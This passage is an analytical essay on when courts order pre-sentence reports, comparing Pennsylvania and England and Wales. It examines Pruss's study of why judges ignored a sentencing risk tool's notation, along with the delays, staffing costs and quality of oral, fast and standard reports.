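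Agency policy cannot require a judge to order a report where the law leaves the choice open. The choice then depends on local habit, and O'Leary cites evidence that practice varies from place to place within California, Oregon, Maryland, Florida and Missouri. Judges in Pennsylvania also differ widely in how often they order reports.

### The rule in England and Wales

Section 30 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires a court to obtain a report on an adult unless it considers one unnecessary. Robinson and Wolcke explain that the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the courts, applies this requirement when a court is considering prison or a community order, a sentence served under supervision outside prison. Prison here includes suspended sentences, which the person serves only if they commit another offence or breach conditions.

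The default is stricter than Pennsylvania's, because the court can skip a report only if it considers the report unnecessary. But the exception has no fixed limits. The Act also does not prescribe a report's form or how long it should take, so an oral report prepared within an hour satisfies it.

People who have studied the rule disagree about whether courts use the exception too little or too much. In a 2015 review of court efficiency, the judge Brian Leveson found that courts often wasted time by adjourning for unnecessary reports, or for written reports when an oral one would do. He wanted judges to go without reports more often and recommended considering a change in the law to support this. Three years later the Centre for Justice Innovation, a charity, concluded that courts already had too much discretion and called for clear guidelines on when a report is required. A significant minority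 of the probation staff it interviewed feared that courts were going without reports because nobody was free to write one on the day. By then the number of reports had been falling for several years.

If that fear is right, judges sometimes find a report unnecessary because none is available. The statute doesn't allow this, but a judge with a full list and no probation officer in the building has an obvious reason to decide that the case is clear enough to sentence without a report.

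### The 2025 dispute over named groups

The Sentencing Council tried to narrow the exception by naming people for whom a court should normally consider a report necessary. It consulted on the idea and published a revised guideline in March 2025. A Council document from 2023 gives the groups:

- people facing two years or less in custody;
- young adults aged 18 to 25;
- women, and people who are pregnant;
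- sole or primary carers;
- members of ethnic, cultural or faith minorities;
- people who have disclosed that they are transgender;
- people with an addiction, a learning disability or a mental disorder;
- people who may have been victims of domestic abuse, trafficking, coercion or exploitation.

Supporters saw the guideline as a way to reduce disparities in the justice system, and they had some evidence that courts used their existing discretion unevenly. Inspectors found that in 2019–20 the share of ethnic minority defendants sentenced without a report ranged from 38 per cent in Bedfordshire to 71 per cent in Kent. Without matching figures for white defendants, these percentages show that practice varied between areas, but not whether ethnic minority defendants were treated differently within them. The Lammy Review of 2017, an inquiry into the treatment of ethnic minorities in criminal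 justice, also suggested that reports may be especially useful when the judge is unfamiliar with a defendant's background.

The government had already piloted its own list in 15 magistrates' courts, starting in 2021. The pilot gave priority for written reports to women, adults aged 18 to 24 and people at risk of custody. The prison and probation service did not make ethnic minorities a separate priority group because it expected them to be over-represented in the other three. People interviewed for the official evaluation, across the professions and regions involved, thought that a separate group would have helped.

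Critics said that the Council's guideline risked creating a "two-tier" justice system. Under the guideline, if two men with the same record committed the same offence and only one belonged to an ethnic minority, the court would normally need a report on that man but could more easily sentence the other without one. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, told the House of Commons that the government disagreed with the guideline, specifically its inclusion of ethnic, cultural and faith minorities.

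The force of the objection depends largely on whether a report benefits the defendant. If it only gives the court information, ordering one favours nobody, and the second man loses nothing he was entitled to. But the Council's supporters valued reports because they expected them to lead to fairer sentences, and a Dutch study found that low-risk defendants with a report were less likely to go to prison than similar people without one. If reports do help defendants, as the supporters expected, then a rule that makes one ethnic group more likely to get them gives that group an advantage, even if the rule is meant to remove a disadvantage.

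The groups overlap, which reduces the practical difference. If both men faced 18 months in custody, the first item on the list would cover them equally. Ethnicity would matter mainly where neither the likely sentence nor any other listed circumstance already called for a report, for instance when the court was considering a community order for a healthy man of 40. A list based only on the likely sentence and on circumstances such as addiction would have met most of the objection, but it would have lost the direct remedy for unfamiliarity that the Lammy Review's argument supports.

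The government published a bill in April 2025, and it became law in June. The new law bars sentencing guidelines about pre-sentence reports from referring to offenders' "different personal characteristics", a phrase that on its face covers much more than ethnicity and religion. It restricts what the Council may write but does not change the court's duty under section 30. For example, a guideline may not tell a judge to order a report on a young defendant because he is Muslim, but the judge may still order one because the defendant's background is unfamiliar.

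### Deciding under a discretionary rule

When the law lets the judge decide whether to order a report, the judge can first consider whether the sentence is already fixed. Suppose the older burglar has entered an open plea and the guidelines permit either probation or a short jail term. A report could affect which he gets.

The case for a report is strongest when the judge is unsure whether to impose prison. If the report could not change that decision, it can affect only the length or conditions of the sentence, though those may still justify ordering it. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* mentions the duration and intensity of supervision among the matters that additional information may help to settle, and a judge who is sure about probation may not know whether the defendant needs drug treatment.

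It is harder for the judge to know what information is missing, but a few questions in court can help before anyone orders a full investigation. The Criminal Procedural Rules Committee proposes that Pennsylvania judges ask every person convicted of a felony, or the person's lawyer, about military service. It expects the answer to help some judges decide whether to order a report. The Committee considered requiring a brain-injury examination for all veterans convicted of felonies, but thought this too broad because some could easily confirm that they had never had an experience likely to cause such an injury. Asking questions first would also work for the burglar. A report may add little if his lawyer can document his health, housing and work and the prosecutor accepts the account, but it may add a great deal if the lawyer met him only that morning.

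Ordering a report can also delay sentencing. Pennsylvania's general limit of 90 days between plea and sentence leaves room for a report, but according to commentary in the Pennsylvania Code and Bulletin, judges may extend it only in extraordinary circumstances, apart from time for a psychiatric or psychological examination. A few weeks' delay may matter little to a defendant on bail, but the investigation could keep a jailed defendant who is likely to get probation locked up longer than the sentence would. Under the commentary, courts should set the sentencing date when they take the plea. If the judge orders the report at the same hearing, the officer can use weeks that might otherwise be lost.

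## Why some judges never order a report

Pennsylvania's rules let judges choose whether to order a pre-sentence report, and many seem to decide by habit. The main evidence comes from Pruss, who asked judges when they order reports and what they do when the guideline form is marked "Additional Information Recommended". Some almost never ordered a report. None was looking to change, and none could point to a case in which the notation had led to an order for one.

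### How Pruss carried out the study

Pruss approached 86 judges by email, post and telephone and through introductions from judges she had already interviewed. Fifteen took part, a response rate of 17 per cent. Five sat in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, and two each in Dauphin, Delaware and York counties. Seven called themselves Democrats, four Republicans and two independents. Pruss also spoke less formally with three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff, partly to check what the judges had told her. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 23 people, but these groups add up to 22.)

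The interviews with judges lasted from 30 minutes to two hours, with a median of 50 minutes. Pruss asked them for a case where the form recommended additional information and they ordered a report, one where they did not order a report despite the recommendation, and one where the tool changed the sentence. These were good questions, because a judge who uses the notation should be able to remember an example.

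Pruss wrote a memo on each interview, checked the machine-made transcripts two or three times and listened to the recordings twice. She then coded the interviews by labelling passages that expressed the same idea. One label marked judges who found reports slow to arrive. She revised the labels as new interviews came in, looked for statements that contradicted her findings, and grouped the labels into seven themes, including ordering habits, training and concerns about the tool. She compared the results with Commission documents, recordings of its meetings and her own observations at the Philadelphia and Allegheny courthouses. She appears to have coded alone, so no one checked whether a second reader would have labelled the passages the same way.

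Two members of the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a community organisation, helped set the scope of the study and commented on a draft of the interview guide for $40 an hour. One had been in prison, and the other supports prisoners and their families. One of them feared that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore a defendant's circumstances, so Pruss added questions about judges' concerns and the personal facts they consider.

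### Three ordering habits

Some of the judges said they ordered a report after every trial that ended in a conviction, some only after trials for more serious offences, and some almost never. Pruss does not say how many judges followed each practice.

A judge who followed the notation would have to change each habit by a different amount:

| Habit | What following the notation would add |
|---|---|
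| A report after every trial | Nothing after a trial, because the judge orders the report anyway |
| A report after serious trials only | Reports in less serious cases where the score is unusually low or high |
| Almost no reports | Reports in about 22 of every 100 scored cases |

The judges in the middle row decide whether to order a report based on the seriousness of the offence, but the notation depends on the risk of reoffending. The Commission had found low-risk and high-risk people at every level of seriousness. A judge who thinks reports are for serious cases has little reason to order one for a woman of 50 convicted of a minor theft, even though her low score produces the notation.

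Judges' ordering habits reflected how useful they found the reports, and nearly half saw little value in them. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous, the reports contain information that judges can get by talking to the defendant. A judge who asks the same questions in court loses little by going without a report that only records what the defendant told the officer. But the judge does lose something if the officer would have checked the answers against school or medical records, or asked about something nobody in court thought to raise.

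Pruss found that the norms for ordering reports differed widely by county, and that in some counties reports already include a risk assessment. Custom and content may reinforce each other, because judges who expect thin reports order few of them, and a probation office that gets few orders has little reason to write better ones. Such a cycle would help explain why the habits were so settled, though the study does not trace it over time.

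Pennsylvania requires judges to give reasons when they go without a report, but some evidently still order almost none. A judge who thinks the county's reports repeat what the defendant says in court can give that as the reason in almost every case.

Judges also told Pruss that reports rarely affected their sentences. They typically said that a report had never "dramatically changed" their mind, even in counties where reports contained a detailed risk assessment. But a report could lead a judge to add drug treatment or take three months off a jail term without dramatically changing the judge's mind. Judges also can't observe the sentence they would have passed without the report, so they may underestimate its influence. Their answers therefore help explain why they don't order reports, but are weaker evidence of how reports affect sentences.

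Delay gave judges another reason. One refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks because "some computer program said so".

### The exception for old criminal records

Judges did see a use for reports when a defendant's criminal record was old. They may then rely on the background information to sentence below the guideline range. Suppose a man of 52 has convictions for burglary and theft from his twenties and now faces a new theft charge. The guideline form may still reflect the old convictions, but a report could tell the judge that he has since held a job for 25 years and that his wife died shortly before the theft.

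The Pennsylvania instrument can easily miss this man, the judges' one clear example of a case where a report is useful, because none of its seven factors measures the time since the last conviction. He gets no points for age and 1 for being male, so if his record and current offence are worth 5 points, he scores 6. That score is in the typical range, so the form contains no recommendation.

### Why the notation changed nothing

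Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall a time when it had affected a decision to order a report.

Many of the others did not know where to find the notation. It appears in a small text box on the guideline form that judges routinely receive, and several asked Pruss to show them where. One had wondered whether the information would come in an email or "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe the county used a risk instrument at sentencing and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Thirteen of the 15 judges had some misconception about the tool. Some thought it showed them the risk score, covered drunk-driving cases or required them to do something to generate the result.

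The Commission had planned to prevent this. The Pennsylvania Code required it to run six months of training and orientation for judges and practitioners, starting in January 2020, before the instrument took effect that July. Commission staff told Pruss that the start of the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. But she also found signs of an older problem with judicial training. One judge mentioned that a continuing education session was playing in the background while they talked. A chief probation officer admitted that the local department had done little to teach judges how to read the risk assessments already in its reports.

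Better training would have shown judges where to look but probably would not have changed many orders, because even the best-informed judges did not act on the notation. Four of the 15 were knowledgeable advocates of other risk tools and of the Commission's wider work, but only one of them said they regularly consulted the Commission's instrument. Some of the four sat in counties where the probation department routinely carries out ORAS, a much more detailed risk-needs assessment developed in Ohio, and includes it in the report. A self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools liked the Commission's instrument but preferred ORAS as "shinier and faster". Two of the probation officers agreed.

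Preferring the ORAS results to the notation makes sense only for a judge who orders reports anyway, because the results come in the report and the notation is meant to help decide whether to order one. A judge who routinely receives the results does not need a prompt to ask for more. In a county whose reports include no such assessment, a judge who followed the notation and ordered a report would still not get an assessment unless the probation office started producing them.

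More than half of the judges wanted other information at sentencing. Some asked how different sentences affect reoffending, and others asked for a full risk-needs assessment or for the reasoning behind the score ("Show me the math"). Some wanted the form to give the risk category, although one wanted it only for low-risk defendants and another only for high-risk ones. The risk summary that the Commission dropped in 2019 would have met some of these requests. Without it, the form gave a recommendation but no reason, so a judge who already doubted the value of reports learned nothing from it about what a report might reveal in the case.

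Critics of the instrument sometimes made the same mistake about it as the judges. *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) warned that judges would learn the defendant's risk classification from the instrument before sentencing, and that this might affect the sentence. The adopted form does not show the classification, and a judge who never reads the notation has no basis for guessing it.

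### The Commission's analysis of ordering rates

The Commission presented its own initial analysis of the instrument's early effects at its 2021 planning meeting. According to Pruss, the analysis showed no change in how often judges ordered reports after the instrument took effect. This finding matters because it comes from the body that built the instrument and does not depend on what 15 judges remembered. It also fits the experience of a probation officer who had feared "a flood of cases" and told Pruss that it had not come.

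How much a flat rate rules out depends on how large a change one would expect. Suppose judges ordered reports in 30 of every 100 cases, in line with the Commission's earlier finding of under a third, and did so equally often whether or not the defendant's score was unusual. If they then ordered a report in all 22 cases with the notation and changed nothing else, the total would rise to about 45, an increase that would show in a comparison of the years before and after.

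But if judges followed the notation in only one in ten of the cases where they would otherwise have gone without a report, the total would rise by between one and two reports per 100 cases. The instrument started in the first months of the pandemic, which disrupted the courts, and the other changes that year could easily hide a rise that small. The Commission's analysis therefore makes widespread compliance very unlikely, but it does not rule out that a few judges sometimes act on the notation.

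The overall rate could also stay the same if judges ordered more reports for people with the notation and fewer for everyone else, in which case the instrument would be working much as the Commission intended. The interviews make this unlikely, because judges who do not read the notation cannot use it to decide who gets a report.

### Distrust, discretion and organisation

Psychologists call a reluctance to follow an algorithm's recommendations "algorithm aversion", and they usually attribute it to a lack of confidence in algorithms. Many of the Pennsylvania judges did have doubts, and about half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. Some raised racial bias, and two said age was an unfair factor because the police are more likely to stop young people from minorities. Others thought an experienced judge did not need a formula, though a younger colleague might.

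Distrust was not the main reason judges ignored the notation, because judges who trusted risk tools did not use it more. A judge who did not know that the instrument existed also could not have rejected its advice out of distrust. A narrow majority of the 15 judges supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, even if not at sentencing, and many wanted more data. One judge who worried about racial bias also said that risk assessment was science and that courts should use it.

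Pruss adds that judges did not give distrust as their primary reason and mentioned it later, when she asked about their other concerns. This is weaker evidence than the behaviour of the tool's natural supporters, because her interview guide left the questions about risk tools in general until last, which partly explains why distrust came up late.

Judges may also have been defending their discretion. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin studied Los Angeles police officers who used crime-prediction software, and prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk tool. Both groups feared that managers would use the technology to monitor them and limit their judgment. They resisted by stalling or by making the data useless.

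The Pennsylvania judges valued their discretion. One said within the first ten seconds of the conversation that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said without prompting that judges dislike being told what to do, though none of them thought this applied to themselves. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges. Such answers are hard to interpret, because a judge who resents interference may instead call a tool unhelpful, which sounds more respectable.

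Still, most of these judges said they complied with the sentencing guidelines, which restrict them far more than the notation does. Pruss also saw no sign that anyone was using the instrument to supervise judges. The Commission could do so, because under the Pennsylvania Code it receives the form on which courts record any additional information, but judges who cannot find the notation are unlikely to feel monitored through it.

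Pruss herself attributes the result to organisational factors: county norms about reports, the changes that the Commission made under pressure, and the poor flow of information to judges. On this account, the Commission tried to influence whether judges ordered a report because that was less controversial than trying to influence the sentence, but judges had already settled that decision and thought it made little difference. One probation officer described the Commission as "trying to make certain groups happy".

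The evidence for this account is stronger in some parts than in others. Poor information explains why many judges never saw the notation, but not why the two who regularly consulted it never acted on it. Settled habits and a low opinion of reports explain both. The Commission's changes also mattered, because they removed what might have led a sceptical judge to reconsider. Lack of money probably contributed too. In July 2019 the Commission asked the public whether to link the instrument to funding for fuller reports, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin, but it went ahead with the instrument without new resources for the officers who would write them. A judge who followed the notation would therefore get the kind of report the county already produced.

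Evidence from Virginia, where judges see the score along with any recommendation for an alternative sentence, also suggests that judges are not generally averse to algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, although judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that judges varied greatly in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it.

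Pennsylvania judges were also divided in their attitudes toward risk tools, but hardly any of them used the instrument. Supporters of risk tools did not stand out, as they should have if attitudes determined use. The difference between the two states may come from showing judges the score, tying it to the sentence, or both, but this comparison cannot show which. Use declined over time in Virginia, which suggests that showing Pennsylvania judges the score would not have guaranteed lasting use there.

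Distrust shaped much of the instrument's final design, even if it explains little of what judges did with it afterwards. Critics' distrust at the public hearings led the Commission to hide the score, and the judges then found the remaining notation useless. Some opponents were content with that outcome. Hannah Sassaman, a community organiser in Philadelphia, said after the vote that the adopted version would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier ones.

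### The small sample

There were too few interviews to show on their own that almost no judge in Pennsylvania acts on the notation. If 18 per cent of the state's judges sometimes ordered a report because of it, a random sample of 15 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The claim therefore also needs support from the Commission's analysis.

The sample was also not random. Pruss thinks judges who knew about risk tools were more likely to agree to an interview and to recommend colleagues like themselves, and some judges declined because they knew nothing about the instrument. This suggests that ignorance of the notation is more common across the state than among the 15 judges interviewed, which strengthens the finding. But some of the judges were recommended by colleagues and may share their views, so the 15 interviews may amount to fewer than 15 independent opinions.

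Pruss stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new information, which qualitative researchers call saturation. In the two largest counties, the answers about whether judges used the tool were repetitive by the third interview. She continued in the three smaller counties, where she expected different politics and ordering habits to go with more use of the tool, and got the same result. That was a fair test of the finding, though none of the five counties is rural. A judge in a small rural court may already know many of the defendants, or may have a probation officer with time to write a fuller report.

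Judges' answers varied widely on when they order reports and why they ignore the tool. The study's conclusions on these two points are less secure than its main finding. Two judges per county are too few to establish a county's norm, and the study offers no way to tell whether judges who almost never order reports are a handful or a large minority.

### The author's activism

Pruss says in the paper that she regularly contributes to local activism against the use of such technology in criminal justice, and that she has attended rallies organised by the coalition that advised her. That coalition, which had testified against the instrument in 2019, helped to choose the questions about it.

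This probably affected some results more than others. Pruss revised the interview guide after an adviser worried that judges would overlook defendants' humanity, and about half of the judges then expressed a similar worry. Some might have said less about it in an interview designed by someone else. Her choice of quotations may also overrepresent strong opinions, since a judge who calls a tool "worthless" is more quotable than one who is mildly indifferent to it.

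Her main finding is less open to challenge. Whether a judge consults the notation is a fairly plain question of fact, and the Commission found no change in ordering rates even though it had every reason to hope for one. The finding also weakens the activists' own warning that the instrument would make sentences harsher and more biased, since it can have little effect on sentences if judges ignore it.

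Pruss concludes that Pennsylvania's case supports abolishing risk instruments, because they take a great deal of money and effort to develop and have shown no significant effect on sentencing. She considers the objection that Pennsylvania's tool failed only because of its design, and answers that tools in other states, most of them used for pretrial decisions, have had small, uneven and often temporary effects.

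Her interviews support only part of this conclusion. They show that Pennsylvania spent nearly ten years on an instrument that made little or no difference to the judges she met, but not what would have happened if probation officers had automatically prepared reports for everyone with an unusual score. The Pennsylvania Bar Association proposed this plan, which would have bypassed the judges' ordering habits. The Virginia evidence also complicates the claim of no effect, because the scores there did change sentences, although Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result.

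### Research since 2023

Later research has neither confirmed nor contradicted the finding. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, analysed the public testimony from the development of the Pennsylvania instrument, but did not examine how often judges order reports. They identified concerns about fair procedure, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process, and recommended that policymakers engage seriously with public comments and be open about their methods.

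A more direct test would compare defendants on either side of the instrument's cut-offs. Defendants who score 4 and 5 are much alike, as are those who score 11 and 12, but only those with 4 or 12 get the notation. If judges respond to the notation, the share of cases with a report should be distinctly higher at 4 than at 5, and at 12 than at 11. The Commission already receives part of the data on the guideline forms. But courts need not record additional information for defendants without the notation, so a researcher would have to get the number of reports on them from the county probation offices.

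## What a report costs in time and staff

A pre-sentence report takes up a probation officer's working hours, which the probation office pays for, and delays the sentence. The court has to find time for another hearing, and a defendant who is in jail may spend extra days there. A change that saves time for one of them can make things harder for another. A court that wants a report the same day, for example, avoids a second hearing but leaves the officer little time to check what the defendant says.

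### Extra days in jail

According to Pruss, a report in Pennsylvania can take 60 days or longer, depending on the county. The judge who refused to keep a defendant in jail on a computer program's advice expected to wait eight weeks for one.

Whether such a wait is worthwhile depends mainly on the sentence the defendant would get without a report. Suppose two men plead guilty and stay in jail because they cannot pay bail. Without a report, one man, who has a low risk score, would get 30 days for a minor theft, and the other would get a year for a burglary linked to his heroin use. A report takes 60 days in either case, and the wait counts towards the sentence.

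| Days in jail after the plea | Thief (likely sentence 30 days) | Burglar (likely sentence one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence at once, without a report | 30 | 365 |
| Report changes nothing | 60 | 365 |
| Report persuades the judge to release him | 60 | 60 |

A thief who would probably be sentenced to 30 days, but waits 60 days in jail for a report, loses 30 days whatever the report contains, even if it convinces the judge that he should never have gone to jail. A burglar who would otherwise serve a year loses nothing by waiting, because he would have spent those 60 days in jail anyway. If the report gets him into treatment instead, he avoids the remaining 305 days. A one-in-four chance of that saves him about 76 days on average.

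A report can therefore shorten a jailed defendant's time in custody only if it arrives before the likely sentence would have ended. This calculation leaves out the chance that the report reveals something that makes the judge harsher, and the chance that the defendant loses a job or flat during two months in custody. That job or flat may have been the best argument for releasing him.

A judge can avoid most of the problem by releasing the thief while the officer prepares the report. The thief then has to return to court and may lose a day's wages, but he is not in jail. A quicker report would also help, since one that took five days could spare him up to 25 days in jail.

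Most of the defendants who get Pennsylvania's notation have low scores, and Pruss points out that low-risk defendants often face minor sentences. If judges had ordered reports for all of them, some could have spent longer in jail waiting, even though the instrument is meant to find candidates for alternatives to prison. Judges who ignored the notation spared these defendants the wait, but they also ignored it for people facing long sentences, who had more to gain from a report.

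England and Wales had 5,440 people in custody between conviction and sentence on 31 March 2026, 13 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). There were 25,714 new entries to this group during 2025, the most in at least a decade. Dividing the number in custody by a year's entries suggests an average stay of roughly eleven weeks. The slowest kind of English pre-sentence report takes about three weeks, so much of the wait probably has other causes, such as a shortage of court dates. The ministry links the recent fall partly to extra sitting days in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases.

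### Pennsylvania's workload forecast

In July 2019 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing estimated that its instrument would recommend about 9,750 assessments a year, about 1,000 of them for people who went to state prison. The Commission expected county probation offices to assess many of the others anyway, because those offices supervise people on probation or on parole from county jails. Its surveys had found that all but two counties already used a risk-needs assessment. The Commission reasoned that if the offices did these assessments before sentencing rather than after, the number of assessments would rise by only 11 per cent.

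That figure matches the 1,000 state-prison cases divided by the other 8,750. The calculation assumes that counties already assess nearly all of those 8,750 people, so that only the 1,000 are new work. But an office that has a tool may not use it on everyone, and it has least reason to use it on low-risk defendants, especially those who get only a fine. If offices already assessed half of the 8,750, the proposal would add 5,375 assessments to an existing 4,375, an increase of 123 per cent.

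The 11 per cent figure is also based on the assumption that doing an assessment earlier adds no work. Before sentence, the officer has to meet a court deadline. Many offices also reassess people later, so the early assessment may not replace a later one. An assessment is only part of a report, and if the judge also wants an account of the offence and of the defendant's family and work, an officer has to write it. But some of the 9,750 would have had a report before sentence even without the instrument, which would reduce the extra work.

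The Commission did not convert its forecast into staff time. If each assessment took one working day and an officer worked 220 days a year, 1,000 assessments would occupy between four and five officers across the state, and 9,750 would occupy about 44. The number actually needed depended on how much existing work the counties could move.

According to Pruss, the county probation chiefs' association told the Commission in 2019 that the instrument was "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources" and would add to the work of already overwhelmed departments. One officer later called it "another unfunded mandate". Another told Pruss that they would like every defendant to have a full assessment someday, but that this would take a lot of resources.

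The Commission had raised the idea of tying the instrument to funding for reports, and of starting with only some cases, such as felonies and the most serious misdemeanours, but it did neither. The expected surge in orders never came, so nobody has tested the 11 per cent forecast in practice.

### Oral, fast and standard reports

England and Wales tried to reduce delay by making reports quicker. An officer usually prepares an oral report on the day the court asks for it. A fast report is a short written report that takes up to five days, and a standard report is longer and takes about 15 working days. When the court adjourns for a written report, the officer may also have time for a fuller assessment with OASys, the probation service's risk-needs tool.

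In 2016 the Probation Service gave its court teams targets for each kind. Robinson and Wolcke report the targets and what followed:

| Kind of report | Usual time | Share before the targets | Target | Share in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | Same day | 27% | 60% | 56% |
| Fast | Up to 5 days | 50% | 30% | About 41% |
| Standard | About 15 working days | 22% | 10% | 3% |

Use of standard reports fell much further than the target required. Probation staff told the Centre for Justice Innovation that courts were increasingly sentencing people in serious or complex cases with only a fast report. Robinson's earlier interviews with court teams suggest this was partly because officers did not always feel supported in proposing a slower report to judges who had grown used to immediate ones.

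Oral reports only postponed some of the work. Staff told the Centre that these reports were generally adequate for sentencing but didn't always help with planning the supervision that followed. When they didn't, the supervising officer had to carry out a full assessment after the court made its order.

Written reports have since become more common again. More than three quarters of reports in the magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious cases, are now fast reports. *The quality of pre-sentence information and advice provided to courts* (Kenton and Moore, 2024) links this change to concerns about the quality of oral reports and to social distancing in courts during the pandemic. Guidance issued in 2025 recommends oral reports for less complex cases. The main consideration under that guidance is whether the officer has enough information to assess risk accurately.

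### The fall in numbers

Courts also receive far fewer reports than in 2015. In *Pre-Sentence Reports: Key Facts and Statistics*, Freund and Wolcke (2025) show that the number fell from 159,278 in 2015 to 66,077 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the courts, and had risen to 99,006 by 2024. They compare the 2024 figure with the 1,149,250 sentences courts passed that year and conclude that reports are rare.

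The resulting share, just under 9 per cent, is a poor guide to whether courts are going without reports they should have. Most of those sentences are minor, such as fines, and the law does not expect a report for them. If courts fined another 200,000 speeding drivers, the share would drop to about 7 per cent without anyone missing a report that the law called for. The same problem affects comparisons between men and women. Women received 21 per cent of sentences in 2024 but only 14 per cent of reports, and Freund and Wolcke caution that this may reflect differences between men's and women's offences.

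A better measure counts only sentences for which a court should normally have a report. According to Kenton and Moore, 85 per cent of community orders involved a report in 2014, but only 45 per cent did in 2019. A fall in the number of community orders could not by itself lower this share, so courts were using reports less.

### What a same-day report leaves out

Kenton and Moore, who work for HM Inspectorate of Probation, analysed 490 reports that inspectors had examined in 26 local probation units between February 2022 and August 2023. The inspectors judged whether each report was analytical and personal enough to support the court's decision, using nine narrower questions as a guide.

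Only 47 per cent of the reports passed. The rate was 39 per cent for the 127 oral reports, 50 per cent for the 347 fast ones and 63 per cent for the standard ones. There were only 16 standard reports, so their result is much less certain. The narrower questions show what the oral reports tended to lack:

| Question about the report | Oral: yes | Fast: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did it draw on enough of the available sources? | 33% | 42% |
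| Did it consider motivation to change? | 56% | 82% |
| Did it consider the effect on victims? | 59% | 75% |
| Did it consider the risk of harm? | 67% | 78% |
| Did it consider the likelihood of reoffending? | 76% | 93% |
| Did it propose an appropriate sentence? | 82% | 91% |

The widest gap is on motivation to change. This matters when a report is meant to check a risk score, because a score built from age and convictions doesn't measure motivation. In the study by the charity Revolving Doors, some people who had been on probation said their interviews felt rushed and left no time to build the trust needed to disclose something traumatic.

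Both kinds of report failed most often on outside checks. In many cases, officers should have asked the police about domestic abuse, or children's services about children at risk, but they did so before the hearing only about half the time. When they did ask, roughly three quarters of the answers arrived before the officer presented the report. The court therefore had an answer in only about four in ten of the cases that needed a check.

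In one case a man had made threats and carried a knife while drunk, with his children present, and he described continuing trouble with his former partner. The officer rated him a low risk to children without contacting the police domestic abuse unit or children's services. A few more days would have helped only if the officer had used them to contact those agencies.

The comparison between oral and fast reports is not controlled. Case difficulty probably does not explain the gap, because officers tend to choose oral reports for simpler cases, which should be easier to report on well. Differences between the writers might explain it. Some judges and magistrates told the Centre for Justice Innovation that reports had become less useful because less qualified staff were writing more of them.

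In the early 1990s, the criminologists Loraine Gelsthorpe and Peter Raynor assessed 142 reports, 21 of which officers had completed the same day. The same-day reports did not differ significantly from the others in average quality, but they discussed the offending less thoroughly and contained less information from third parties. With only 21 same-day reports, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in overall quality.

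The share of reports that inspectors passed fell from 71 per cent of 802 reports in 2018–19 to 47 per cent in the later sample, partly because the inspectors changed the test. From October 2021 they made it clearer that a missing check on domestic abuse or child safety could count against a report. Scores on nearly all the other narrower questions stayed about the same or rose, so the drop does not show that reports became worse in general. The later sample also contained a much smaller share of oral reports, which should have raised the pass rate.

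Inspectors passed 30 per cent of reports on people from ethnic minorities and 50 per cent of those on white people. The difference remained significant after Kenton and Moore allowed for other characteristics. Ordering more reports for a group therefore does not ensure that those reports are good.

The Probation Service's own quality measure is more favourable. *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2026* reports that the service's pre-sentence advice met the target rating of "Amber/Green" in the year to March 2026. When inspectors asked magistrates about some 30 oral reports for a 2017 inspection, the magistrates approved of the advice in all but one case. But magistrates cannot know what an officer would have learned from enquiries that were never made.

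### The pilot in 15 courts

In March 2021 the government launched a pilot in 15 magistrates' courts, accepting some delay in return for fuller reports. Officers received extra training and were to write a fast report on every defendant in three priority groups (women, young adults and people at risk of a short prison term), even if the court had to adjourn for up to five days. To save time elsewhere, the pilot encouraged defence lawyers to request reports before the first hearing, so that the court could sentence defendants as soon as they pleaded guilty.

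Rizk and Bhakta's *A process evaluation of the Pre-Sentence Report pilot* (2023), written for the Ministry of Justice, covers the pilot's first phase. Between April and October 2022 they interviewed 38 probation officers, court staff, judges and magistrates, collected 189 survey responses and held three workshops. They also compared probation records from the pilot courts with those from other magistrates' courts.

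From May 2021 to October 2022, a larger share of cases had a report in the pilot courts than elsewhere. The pilot may not have caused the difference, because these courts may always have ordered more reports. The Probation Service chose them partly on whether the courts themselves thought they could cope, and the comparison includes no data from before the pilot. Within the pilot courts, reports were about as common for other defendants as for the priority groups. The pilot may have changed the courts' habits for all defendants, or it may have had little effect.

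Officers had to find time for the extra writing. One told the evaluators that it was "a lot more work for us" and came with no additional time or staff. The pilot provided a remote team to write reports on defendants outside the priority groups, but not all officers seem to have known about it. Officers still had a target of delivering 60 per cent of reports orally on the day, which conflicted with the instruction to produce more written reports.

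Staff at one court took "at risk of custody" to include anyone for whom the magistrates had not ruled out prison. So many cases then needed an adjournment that delays grew from five days to three weeks. Adjournments also made more work for the courts, because a new bench of magistrates often had to hear the whole case again.

Requesting reports before the first hearing could have avoided much of this delay, but hardly anyone did so. About 55 per cent of the probation staff surveyed and 54 per cent of the judges and magistrates had never dealt with such a request. Defendants often did not know to see a lawyer before the day of the hearing, and officers feared that a report would be wasted if the plea changed.

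It is also unclear how much the delays improved the reports. Of the 71 judges and magistrates surveyed, 34 per cent thought quality had risen and 15 per cent disagreed, while most of the rest had no firm view. Many interviewees thought the reports had already been good, although at about that time inspectors were failing more than half of the reports they examined nationally. One officer was "never totally convinced by the adjournment", because the fuller reports on women seldom led to a different recommendation. Rizk and Bhakta could not interview defendants, so the evaluation contains no direct evidence of the burden the extra hearings placed on them.

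### Whether faster reports bring more requests

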